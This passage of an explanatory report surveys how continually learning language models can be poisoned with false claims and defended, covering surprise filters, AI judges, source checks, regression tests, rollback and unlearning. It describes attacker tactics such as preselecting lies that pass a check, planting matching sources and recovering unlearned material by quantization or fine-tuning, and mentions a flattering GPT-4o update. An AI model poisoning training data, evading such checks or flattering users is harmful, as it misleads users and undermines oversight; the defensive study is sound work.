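where $E_1$ is the error after the first generation. After 20 generations, replacing the data makes this error 20 times as large, while accumulating it makes the error at most 1.64 times as large. Their experiments with language models showed the same contrast. Most developers keep their old data, so the replacement experiments describe an unusually bad case.

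However, accumulation doesn't make generated text as useful as real text. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can prevent a larger training set from improving results, again for simplified models.

Training on a model's own answers isn't harmful in itself. It reduced forgetting in the experiments with reinforcement learning and self-distillation, where a reward or a better-informed teacher determined what the model learned from each answer. The collapse experiments used output with no such correction. They also measured how well models predicted text, not how often they made false claims, so they provide little direct evidence about hallucination. Keeping the old data would not remove a falsehood that an earlier version of the model had spread across hundreds of web pages, especially if it concerned a recent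 event that the old data didn't cover.

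## Deciding which claims to learn

A system that learns from conversations, ratings or web pages needs a way to keep out false claims. An acceptance check is a test that a claim must pass before the system may learn it. A stricter check usually admits fewer false claims but rejects more true ones. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) tried several checks on the same mixture of true and false claims.

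### The experiment

The researchers invented 120 people and gave each one a birthplace, profession, language, instrument and sport. They used 400 of the resulting 600 facts as true claims that no model could have learned beforehand. They made lies about invented people by changing the answers in some of the remaining 200. The lies about known facts came from CounterFact, the dataset of false statements used to test editing, and the researchers kept only those that contradicted something the model had already learned. The two kinds of lie were equally common.

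The poison rate is the share of lies in this mixture. At the usual rate of 30%, there were 171 lies and 400 truths. The system read the claims in groups of 16 and trained an adapter on those that passed its checks, along with some claims it had accepted earlier.

Afterwards, the researchers tested the model on every lie in the stream, including those that the checks had rejected. They counted a lie about an invented person as absorbed if the model ranked it first among the 12 to 18 possible answers, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. They counted a lie about a known fact as absorbed if the model gave it a higher probability than the truth, which it never did before training.

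The study is a preprint, and its models are small. Most of the results come from a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, though the main comparisons gave similar results in two models with about 3 billion. Each claim was a single short fact, so the experiment doesn't show how well the checks would work on a long article or a one-sided argument.

### Selecting surprising claims

Some learning methods favour text that the model predicts poorly, as TLM does with users' questions. Metales and Grabenheinrich measured the surprise $s(c)$ of a claim $c$ as the logarithm of the perplexity of its answer tokens, such as "Greece" in "Milan is in Greece".

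The system learned a claim if its surprise was above 1, which corresponds to a typical token probability below 37%. If the model gives "Greece" a probability of 0.01% as Milan's country, the lie that Milan is in Greece scores 9.2. A true claim about a stranger's birthplace, with a probability of 5%, scores 3.0. The system would learn both claims, and the lie has the higher score.

With surprise as the only check, the model absorbed 99% to 100% of the lies about known facts and 68% to 86% of the lies about invented people. The researchers also trained a model on the same number of claims from each group, chosen at random. Under both the surprise rule and random selection, about 255 of every 1,000 claims learned were lies, which matches their share of the stream. But the model trained on random claims absorbed only 88.9% of the lies about known facts, against 99.5% for the surprise rule. Surprise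 was therefore no better than chance at filtering out lies overall, and slightly worse against lies that contradicted the model's knowledge.

These results count against using surprise to decide which claims to believe from an open stream, but not against every use of it. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on all the new examples and uses surprise only to choose which ones to store and replay later, because the model is more likely to forget examples it finds difficult. The paper tests this on standard datasets, where nobody had planted lies.

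### Asking a judge

A second model can judge each claim before the system learns it. To find out how much the judge's accuracy matters, Metales and Grabenheinrich simulated judges that were right between 60% and 90% of the time. If a judge is right with probability $a$, then out of $T$ truths and $L$ lies, the expected share of lies among the claims that pass is

$$\frac{L(1-a)}{L(1-a)+Ta}$$

A judge that is right 90% of the time would accept about 360 of the 400 truths and 17 of the 171 lies, so about 4.5% of the accepted claims would be lies. The measured share was 5.3%, or about three more lies than expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

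| Judge's accuracy | Lies expected to pass | Truths expected to pass | Expected share of lies | Measured share of lies | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68 | 240 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 60% |
| 70% | 51 | 280 | 15.5% | 15.3% | 67% |
| 80% | 34 | 320 | 9.7% | 9.8% | 71% |
| 90% | 17 | 360 | 4.5% | 5.3% | 80% |

The model learned nearly every lie that the judge approved and very few others. Its safety therefore depends on how accurately the judge assesses the lies an attacker chooses, and an attacker can try many lies to find ones that pass. The simulated judges always gave the same verdict on the same claim, so repeating a check would not have caught a mistake.

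As with the detectors of harmful edits, false alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If the stream had contained only four lies, the same 90% judge would have blocked three or four of them while rejecting 40 truths. A developer who rarely sees an attack may decide that this is too many truths to lose, but developers usually don't know the poison rate in advance.

### Comparing a claim with the model's old answer

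Metales and Grabenheinrich also tried a check that needs no judge. It asks the original model, before any updates, for its own answer $\hat y$ and measures how much less likely the claim is:

$$g(c)=s_0(c)-s_0(\hat y)$$

Here $s_0$ is the surprise under the original model. The system holds the claim back if $g$ is at least 6, which means that the model's own answer is at least about 400 times as probable per token. If the model gives Italy a probability of 0.9 and Greece 0.0001, $g$ is 9.1 for the claim about Milan, so the system holds it back. For a stranger's birthplace, the model's best guess might have a probability of 0.2 and the claim 0.05, so $g$ is only 1.4 and the claim passes.

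In a fresh sample, this check held back 76% of the lies about known facts and 27% of the true new facts. A threshold of 4 would have raised those figures to 92% and 42%, and a threshold of 8 would have lowered them to 54% and 14%. The check couldn't identify lies about invented people because the model had no firm answer for them to contradict.

Genuine news is a more serious problem. When a prime minister leaves office, the successor's name contradicts the model's old answer just as a lie would. The researchers added 100 genuine changes to the stream and used AUC to measure how well the gap separated lies from these changes. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie has a larger gap than a randomly chosen genuine change. The check scored 0.53, where chance would give 0.5. It held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the genuine changes.

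This result was almost inevitable because the genuine changes, like the lies, were CounterFact statements. The researchers had declared them to be true from then on, so nothing in their wording could distinguish them from the lies. Real news may differ from real lies in ways that help a little. But the check can only detect that a claim contradicts the original model, and the original model may be wrong. If a model learned a popular myth in pretraining, the check would preserve the myth and hold back the correction.

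An attacker who can run the original model can also get around the check by testing lies in advance and submitting only those with a small gap. Only 23% of the lies about known facts had a small enough gap. But when the system combined the check with phi4, a real judge with 14 billion weights, 11.5% of these preselected lies passed both, compared with 2.6% of unselected lies. The check is still useful because it cut calls to the judge by 43%.

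### Letting trusted sources decide

To recover the genuine changes, the researchers let a claim through without asking the judge if a trusted source gave the same answer. The table shows the results with a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time and trusted sources that covered half of the claims.

| Checks | Genuine changes learned | New facts learned | Lies about known facts absorbed | Lies per 1,000 learned claims |
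|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90% | 81% | 18% | 44 |
| Judge and old answers | 24% | 60% | 7% | 32 |
| Judge, old answers and trusted sources | 62% | 72% | 9% | 24 |

Checking claims against sources recovered about half of the true claims that the comparison with old answers had held back. With a source for every claim, the check recovered all of them, and the model learned 98% of the genuine changes. No lie passed this check, because the researchers had given no lie a matching source.

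They then removed that protection. When an attacker planted matching sources for 10% of the lies about known facts, the number of lies per 1,000 learned claims rose from 23 to 35. With planted sources for 30% of the lies, it rose to 65, which was worse than the 41 with the judge alone. The extra check let these false claims bypass the judge by the same route that had saved genuine news from rejection.

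Honest sources can also be out of date. When 30% of the sourced changes came with a source that still gave the old answer, the model learned 48% of the genuine changes instead of 63%. One remedy is to attach a date to every claim. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) does this in a test for Japanese users, where the correct verdict on who runs a company depends on the month. It also limits evidence to a fixed list of accountable websites. Such a list would exclude most planted pages, but it would also exclude true claims that first appear on other sites.

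### How real judges err

The simulated judges were as likely to accept a false claim as to reject a true one, but real judges made very different mistakes. The table gives the percentage of claims that phi4 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 accepted.

| Claim | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| True new fact with a source | 99 | 65 |
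| True new fact without a source | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine change with a source | 30 | 40 |
| Genuine change without a source | 4 | 1 |

Both judges accepted few lies but rejected every new truth that came without a source. They also rejected most genuine changes that contradicted their training, even though they were told in their instructions that the source was correct. The researchers tried Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on a stream without genuine changes. It approved about two of 170 lies, and the truths it rejected were almost exactly those without a source. The model it supervised learned 51% of the new facts, compared with 86% under a perfect judge.

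Letting sources bypass the judge helped here too. Together, this and the comparison with old answers raised the share of genuine changes that the model learned under phi4 from 19% to 47%, and cut lies per 1,000 learned claims from 23 to 9.

Part of this strictness may come from the judge's instructions, which were to act as a strict fact-checker and answer only "true" or "false", with no option for "unsure". Some of the genuine changes were also strange, because CounterFact contains statements that no event could make true, such as a new profession for a long-dead physicist. A judge might more readily accept a plausible change, such as a new prime minister.

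Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, provide some support for this. They asked 13 models whether an answer matched a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. The effect was small for facts that change quickly. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so a developer can reduce the problem by choosing a better judge. A more direct prompt helped less, cutting GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 points to 34.1, and asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

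Judges aren't always strict. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) used models to check notes against the history they came from before an agent saved them. One model accepted about 90% of the valid notes but also 77% to 85% of the unsupported ones. The test included only 78 unsupported notes, which were probably more plausible than an invented birthplace. Developers should therefore measure separately how many false claims a judge accepts and how many true ones it rejects, using the kind of claim it will receive in practice.

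When claims are difficult, evidence matters more than a judge's general ability. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the website PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Without search, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Reasoning hardly helped, and web search helped moderately. Summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the best score to 0.90, but every summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could copy it, which wouldn't be possible for a claim that nobody has checked.

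Requiring a source also causes more problems as subjects become more obscure. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked about 20,000 claims from encyclopaedia articles written by a language model. As the subjects became less well known, the share of claims confirmed by evidence fell from 94% to 56%, while the share contradicted stayed below 2%. The rest were impossible to verify. Some of them may be false, but a system that learned only confirmed claims would probably reject many true ones.

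### Asking several judges

A vote among judges seems likely to correct individual mistakes. For $N$ judges that are each right with probability $p$, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share that are right:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' results. If $\rho$ is zero, adding judges makes the majority more and more reliable. If it is 0.3, ten judges provide as much information as $10/(1+9\times0.3)\approx2.7$ independent ones, and adding more judges cannot raise that number above about 3.3.

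Real models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Mixing different kinds of models may help. Of the combinations tested in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), frontier models mixed with open-weight ones gave the most independent information and the most accurate votes.

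A developer could also require every judge to approve a claim, but this would reject more true claims. If three judges each accept 90% of true claims and their errors are independent, only 73% of true claims pass all three.

### Counting independent sources

Agreement between sources raises the same difficulty, because sources may copy one another. If three independent sources each have a 10% chance of stating a particular falsehood, the chance that all three state it is 0.1%. If the second and third simply copy the first, the chance is 10%. The Pravda network's many websites would count as a single source under this reasoning, if the system could tell they were connected.

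*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) applies this idea to lessons that agents propose to save. People labelled 120 of these lessons by whether the system could safely save them. The researchers then compared several rules that could accept a lesson, reject it or send it to a person. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Rule | Unsafe, among lessons accepted automatically | Safe lessons accepted automatically | All lessons sent to a person |
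|---|---|---|---|
| Check the source and where the lesson applies | 37.1 | 98.5 | 4.2 |
| Ask GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 97.0 | 37.5 |
| Estimate how much of the support is independent | 3.2 | 44.8 | 69.2 |
| Send every lesson without independent support to a person | 3.3 | 88.1 | 49.2 |

Estimating independence made the system much safer but left people to review more than two thirds of the lessons. The simpler rule in the last row was about as safe and required less review. These differences are based on very few cases, since the 3.2% is one unsafe lesson out of 31. On lessons held out for testing, the unsafe share was 11.1%.

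A system can also keep a record of how reliable each source has been. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) gives reliable sources more weight in a vote, and notes that estimating reliability usually takes a lot of work by human fact-checkers. In *Grading the Narrators*, Raja (2026) grades every person or program that handled a claim before it reached the system. He borrows this from the study of hadith, reports about the Prophet Muhammad that Muslim scholars assess partly by the reliability of each person who passed them on. A chain of handlers is only as reliable as its weakest member, but an independent chain with the same claim can raise its grade.

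Raja tested the method on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, after corrupting some of them. The system passed on none of the corrupted claims, but it never passed on more than 10% of all claims. It also failed to grade the program with the highest error rate, because that program had handled too few of the claims used for grading. An attacker could exploit this weakness by using a new account for each lie.

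Waiting for a second source could exclude even more claims. When Raja compared sentences from two physics textbooks by different authors, only 0.5% matched closely enough to count as corroboration. His method probably missed facts that the books worded very differently, but most local or specialist facts have far fewer sources than basic physics.

### Human review

People can investigate claims that no automatic check can resolve, but there are too few of them to review everything. According to *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), more than 400 fact-checking organisations complete about 110,000 checks a year. Reviewers also disagree. In a study by Qi and colleagues, two people labelled 133 lessons from outside coding agents and agreed on only 59%. After settling their differences, they judged none of the lessons safe to save automatically.

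Community Notes, a system in which users of X write and rate notes on other people's posts, spreads the work among far more people but is still slow. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) puts the average time to publish a note at 15 hours, by which point a post has usually reached 80% of its audience. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a delay of more than 65 hours after a misleading post, and cites an average of up to four days for professional fact-checkers. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes about health never received enough ratings to get a verdict.

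Such delays matter less for a model updated through a new release every few months than for a social network. Its developers can wait four days for a verdict, and users get the old answer in the meantime. Waiting isn't possible when a model updates its weights during a conversation.

Human fact-checking also produces few confirmations. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) notes that only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of Snopes's were true or mostly true. By rule, X doesn't display Community Notes confirming that a post is accurate. But when users asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check posts, 51.4% of its clear verdicts were that the post was true. Grok makes mistakes, but an earlier study found that it agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each other. A developer who collected claims only from published fact-checks would therefore get many refutations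 but miss much of the accurate information that people doubt.

Some of the missing confirmations are available in X's public data. Wack and Warren found 2,981 notes there that confirm posts users had asked Grok about. Ordinary readers can't see these notes, but a developer could use them as evidence, though an attacker can write such notes too.

### Holding claims until evidence arrives

A system can postpone deciding whether to learn a new claim that has no source. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest keeping the claim in an erasable store, with a record of where it came from, and training it into the weights only after enough independent confirmations arrive. They haven't tested this. In their experiment, about 180 claims per run were still unresolved after the system had consulted its trusted sources, and they didn't measure how much work it would take to review them.

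The more harm a mistake would do, the more confirmation the system should require. The scoring rule for guesses also applies here. If learning a falsehood does nine times as much harm as learning a truth does good, the system should learn a claim only when it is more than 90% likely to be true. That threshold may suit a change in a recommended drug dose, but the system could accept a café's new opening hours on much weaker evidence. For facts that change often, Metales and Grabenheinrich recommend retrieval instead of training.

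## Testing, releasing and undoing an update

Even a good acceptance check lets some false claims through, so a developer also needs to test each update before releasing it and be able to reverse it afterwards. Suppose a city runs an assistant for its residents and trains the model each month on about 500 newly approved claims. One of this month's claims, that residents no longer need a permit to cut down a large tree, is false.

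### From training to release

The table shows what each step of a careful release could tell the city about this update.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned data: save the exact training set, with the source and date of each claim | Changes to the data after approval, and which update introduced a claim | Whether the claim is true |
| Regression test: repeat a fixed set of old questions | Broad forgetting | A changed answer to any question outside the set |
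| Safety test: send harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | Refusals that have become too weak or too frequent | A backdoor whose trigger nobody knows |
| Trial: give the new version to a small share of users | Crashes, delays and complaints about common tasks | Rare errors, and errors that users don't notice |
| Monitoring: track complaints and repeat the tests after full release | Problems that develop slowly or affect few people | Errors that nobody reports or tests for |
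| Rollback: restore the previous version | Whether a problem disappears with the update, which helps to find the cause | False text that the system has already saved or published |

Safety tests need many requests to rule out uncommon failures. If the model refuses all of 300 randomly chosen harmful requests, the city can be about 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 1% of requests like them. This estimate doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose requests at random. The city also has to repeat the test after every update, because the damage from one round of training depends on the rounds before it.

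A trial on real users is a poor way to find the false claim about trees. If the assistant has 20,000 conversations a day and one in 2,000 is about tree permits, a trial with 1% of users will include such a conversation about once every ten days. The person asking probably doesn't know the rule and so won't object to the answer. If the trial measures approval, a worse version can also score higher, as the flattering GPT-4o update did in OpenAI's trial.

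The city could learn more by sending the same questions to the old and new versions and reviewing the answers that differ. These would include the answer about tree permits, but also hundreds of correct changes, and a reviewer would need the current bylaw to tell them apart. The city should also record which version gave each answer, so that if it discovers the error in March, it can contact the residents who received the false advice.

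### A regression test that stops early

Metales and Grabenheinrich built a regression test as the main safety check for their experiment with true and false claims. After training on each batch, they tested the model on up to 200 known facts. For each fact $i$, they measured $d_i$, how far the model's preference for the true answer over a false one had dropped from the original model's.

Learning true claims also shifts these preferences, so the test has to distinguish normal drift from harmful drift. From training without lies, the researchers set the normal average drop $\mu_0$ at 0.446 and counted a further drop $\delta$ of 0.203 as harmful. After $n$ facts, they calculated a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better harmful drift explains the results than normal drift:

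$$\Lambda_n=\frac{n\,\delta}{v}\Big(\bar d-\mu_0-\frac{\delta}{2}\Big)$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average of the drops so far and $v$ is their variance. The ratio is positive when the average drop is above 0.5475, the midpoint between the two levels, and negative when it is below.

The test scores 25 facts at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. It undoes the batch if $\Lambda_n$ reaches 2.77, meaning the results are 16 times as likely under harmful drift as under normal drift, and keeps the batch if $\Lambda_n$ falls to −1.56. If the test reaches 200 facts without a decision, it undoes the batch when $\Lambda_n$ is above zero. With a variance of 1, the test detects harm after 150 facts if the drops average 0.65, and approves the batch after 75 if they average 0.40. The thresholds correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing real harm, but the researchers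 don't claim that their version guarantees these rates.

The table shows the results when lies made up 30% of the incoming claims and a simulated judge had already screened them.

| Judge's accuracy | Batches undone per run | Lies among learned claims, without and with test | New facts learned, without and with test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26.3 | 22.2% and 22.0% | 60% and 46% |
| 70% | 38.3 | 15.3% and 14.7% | 67% and 40% |
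| 80% | 15.3 | 9.8% and 10.2% | 71% and 63% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 5.3% and 5.3% | 80% and 79% |

With the 70% judge, the test reduced the share of lies that the model absorbed by about a third, from 31% to 20%, but it also reduced the new facts learned by about 40%. The researchers point out that simply training more gently would also have reduced both. The number of undone batches didn't rise steadily as the judge became less accurate, but this may be chance, since the figures average only three runs.

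Stricter tests performed worse. Before the researchers allowed for normal drift, the test undid more than half of the batches even when the stream contained no lies. Another rule, which undid any batch that lowered the model's score on old facts by more than two percentage points, undid 94 of 100 batches when half of the new claims were lies.

### Why general tests miss a planted fact

Training on a false claim, like training on a true one, mainly disturbs answers about subjects that the model represents in a similar way. The false claim about tree permits leaves the model's answer about a French composer's birthplace intact because the two subjects have almost nothing in common. Metales and Grabenheinrich's 200 test facts were all unrelated to the incoming claims.

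A larger general test helps little. If the false claim changes the answers to one in every million questions that people might ask, a random set of 10,000 questions has a 1% chance of including one of them, and a set of 100,000 has a chance of less than 10%. This is also why inserting false facts through editing or poisoned ratings barely changed general knowledge scores.

The test also evaluates a whole batch at once. The 70% judge would approve about nine claims in a batch of 16, including one or two lies. If the test detects harm, it discards all nine without identifying the lies.

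### Tests built around each update

The city could instead write test questions about the subject of each new claim. For the claim about trees, it might ask whether a resident needs a permit, then rephrase the question and ask again. It might also ask about related rules, such as those for hedges, and about consequences, such as the fine for felling a tree without permission. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest such tests but did not try them.

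Such questions would show that the model's answer had changed, but not whether the new answer was right. The answer would change in the same way if the council really had abolished the permit. If the city writes both the question and the expected answer from the claim, the model can pass the test by repeating the lie. The expected answers must therefore come from a separate source, such as the official text of the bylaw.

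Checking for contradictions doesn't solve this problem either. After learning the false claim, the assistant might say that nobody needs a permit but still quote the fee for one. That contradiction could warn of a false update, but models often fail to update the consequences of true facts as well, so the check would probably flag many genuine changes.

The test should also ask each question in its original wording and several others. In one part of Metales and Grabenheinrich's experiment, models gave 71% to 79% of the new facts they had been taught when asked in the original wording, but only 39% to 41% when the question was rephrased. Lies about known facts also carried over poorly to rephrased questions. A single rephrased question could therefore miss a lie that a resident would get by using the original wording.

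Developers can measure an update's accidental damage by asking the model about neighbouring facts. Some damage is unavoidable, so a developer who tolerates none would reject useful updates. In the experiment, systems that learned most of the genuine changes kept 91% to 93% of their old facts, while one that blocked most of the changes kept 97%.

### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate in advance how far a model's weights can move without breaking a requirement. They look for a region $T$ around the current weights in which every possible model meets it:

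$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big]\le\delta\qquad\text{for every }\theta'\text{ in }T$$

Here $\phi$ measures the error of a model with weights $\theta'$ on question $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $\delta$ is the highest average error allowed. If training produces weights outside the region, the method moves them to a point inside it. The guarantee then holds for any training data and any training algorithm, even if an attacker wrote all the data.

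In practice, the region is a box that gives each weight a lowest and highest value. Suppose a model has two weights, $(3,1)$, and multiplies them by an example's features, $(1,2)$, to get a score of 5. Any positive score gives the right answer. If each weight can move by up to 1.5, the lowest possible score is $5-1.5-3=0.5$, so the answer is right everywhere in the box. If training proposes $(6,-1)$, which is outside the box, the method moves each weight back to its nearest limit. This gives $(4.5,-0.5)$ and a score of 3.5.

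The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The original model must already meet the requirement, and the test questions must be an independent random sample of the questions it covers. A finite sample also leaves some uncertainty. If the calculation certifies 90% accuracy on 1,000 sampled questions, the guarantee for all such questions at 95% confidence is

$$0.90-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times1000}}\approx 0.86$$

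The calculation also assumes that the network's activation functions, which transform the numbers between layers, never decrease as their input rises. Many current language models use functions that violate this condition slightly, though Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say there are ways to relax it.

They tested small models. One recognised handwritten digits with two small convolutional layers and a final dense layer. For photographs, they updated only the end of an 18-layer network. To detect hate speech and classify the sentiment of reviews, they updated a single layer whose input was numerical representations of text from large language models. They certified useful minimum accuracies for these classifiers, but not for text that a language model writes.

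Larger networks are harder because the calculation assumes the worst case at every layer, even when those worst cases couldn't occur together. The bounds loosen with each layer, so the safe box shrinks and can effectively freeze the early layers.

A safe region can also limit how much the model learns. In one experiment with digits, the model reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers used a sample of that task's data to decide which weights should stay free to change, accuracy rose to 73%. A developer often doesn't have such a sample, because getting one requires knowing what the next update will be about.

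Even a perfect version of the method would not stop the false claim about trees, because the requirement covers only average accuracy on chosen questions. If none of those questions is about tree permits, the model can learn the claim without affecting the average. Even if one is, its answer can change as long as the average stays high enough. The method protects against forgetting and could protect refusals, but like a regression test, it can miss a new false claim.

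### Restoring a snapshot

The quickest way to remove a bad update is to load a snapshot of the weights saved before it. Metales and Grabenheinrich's system also restored the state of the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights. The optimizer keeps running averages from recent training, so if only the weights were restored, the rejected batch could still influence the next update.

However, restoring a snapshot also discards every good update made since. If the city discovers the false claim after six months, restoring the older model removes about 3,000 claims to get rid of one. With versioned data, the city can instead retrain the old snapshot on everything except the false claim and any other claims from the same source. This removes the false claim's influence from the weights, but the city has to repeat six months of training and testing.

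Restoring the weights doesn't change anything stored elsewhere. The assistant may have saved the false rule in the memory it keeps for a user, or a resident may have posted the assistant's answer on a website. The city would need to delete the saved copies and block the claim, or the model could learn it again in a later update.

### Whether unlearned facts return

Unlearning tries to remove something from the current model without going back to a snapshot. A simple method pushes down

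$$L=L_{\text{keep}}-\lambda L_{\text{forget}}$$

where the first term trains the model on text it should still know and the second, with its minus sign, makes the unwanted text less likely. The difficulty is that a model may stop giving an answer while its weights still hold much of what it needs to produce it.

Compressing a model can bring back an answer it was meant to forget. Developers often use quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer possible values, to make the model cheaper to run. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes quantization as one of the easiest attacks on unlearning because it needs no special prompts or further training. A developer could also bring the answer back by accident when preparing the model for release.

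*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains why. Unlearning usually changes each weight slightly, to protect the model's other abilities. If 4-bit rounding allows only multiples of 0.1, for example, a change from 0.52 to 0.54 disappears because both values round to 0.5. Rounding to 8 bits allows 256 values instead of 16 and usually preserves the difference. In tests on Llama 2 7B, 4-bit rounding weakened most unlearning methods, while 8-bit results stayed closer to those of the uncompressed model. Unlearning without the first term in the formula appeared to survive 4-bit rounding, but it had badly damaged the model's other abilities.

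The same thing could happen to useful updates, since careful training methods also keep changes small. Developers should therefore test the compressed model that users will receive, not just the original.

Newer methods resist rounding better, though not completely. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* reports that its method still works after 4-bit rounding. But its score for remembered knowledge (lower means more forgotten) rose from 19.4 to 28.8 on news articles, while falling from 30.9 to 25.5 on books. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that looks for weight values where small changes, such as rounding, are less likely to restore the forgotten material. The method reduced the recovery of forgotten knowledge and altered only about 0.1% of the weights.

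A lower score can be misleading. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out that compression may damage a model so much that it can't answer any questions, which looks like successful forgetting. It also found that removed books and articles returned much more readily after compression than removed knowledge about dangerous subjects did. So a developer can't assume that a method will work equally well on different material.

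Further training is another test, and an important one for a model that keeps learning. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained models to forget a set of facts and then fine-tuned them on other data. With its best method and settings, the model then correctly answered only 3% of questions about the forgotten facts. Under a stronger attack, the figure was 5% after 200 training steps and 15% after 1,000. *RepSelect* (2026) found that its method almost completely resisted rounding and training on harmless text, but direct fine-tuning to recover the knowledge was the strongest attack on every method it tested.

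Prompts alone can also recover forgotten material. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports leak rates of 11.6% for its own method and 16.5% and 19.8% for two others in tests with prompts designed to get around the unlearning.

A model that relearns a fact hasn't necessarily kept a trace of it, because any model can learn the fact from the new examples. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, therefore gives the same examples to a reference model that never saw the material. If the unlearned model learns faster, it probably kept some trace of the material. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) used rounding and relearning to check 20 measures of forgetting on 150 unlearned models.

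These experiments removed material such as books, hazardous knowledge and obscure facts, not lies that a model had recently learned from users. A recent lie might be easier to remove, because it came from only a few examples and the developer can use the snapshot from before the update as a reference model. Until someone tests this, retraining from the snapshot is the safer choice for a serious error, and unlearning is better suited to a temporary repair.

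### Rules for systems that change after release

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main rules on continual learning cover only high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement, and some AI in products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk, although the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

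According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security throughout its life. If it keeps learning, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such feedback loops can gradually change the data a model receives until it no longer resembles the test data. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and poisoned pretrained components. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness but doesn't require a rollback system.

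Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, when an update is a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, includes the definition of this term as a change after release that the initial assessment did not plan for and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

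For systems that keep learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the initial assessment must have covered the change. A company that retrains a hiring tool every month could therefore specify the data sources, tests and limits on accuracy beforehand. This would be much harder for a system that learns whatever its users say. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

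This account of Article 43 follows the wording on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which carries a notice that it doesn't yet include amendments from July 2026. Those amendments are in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. According to the National Law Review, it took effect on 27 July and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in products. So neither article's requirements for these systems apply yet.

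The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, in which it describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one. The FDA's guidance on writing a plan isn't binding, but a manufacturer that relies on an authorised plan has to follow that plan. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present their guarantees as a possible way to meet the FDA's expectations, although a plan can rely on ordinary tests rather than mathematical proof.

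The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes several kinds of poisoning in its 2025 report on attacks against machine learning. The report lists possible defences, such as cleaning training data and checking that downloaded datasets match the publisher's original, but NIST warns that existing defences have limits. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends plans for monitoring, incident response, recovery and managing changes after release. Both documents are voluntary guidance.

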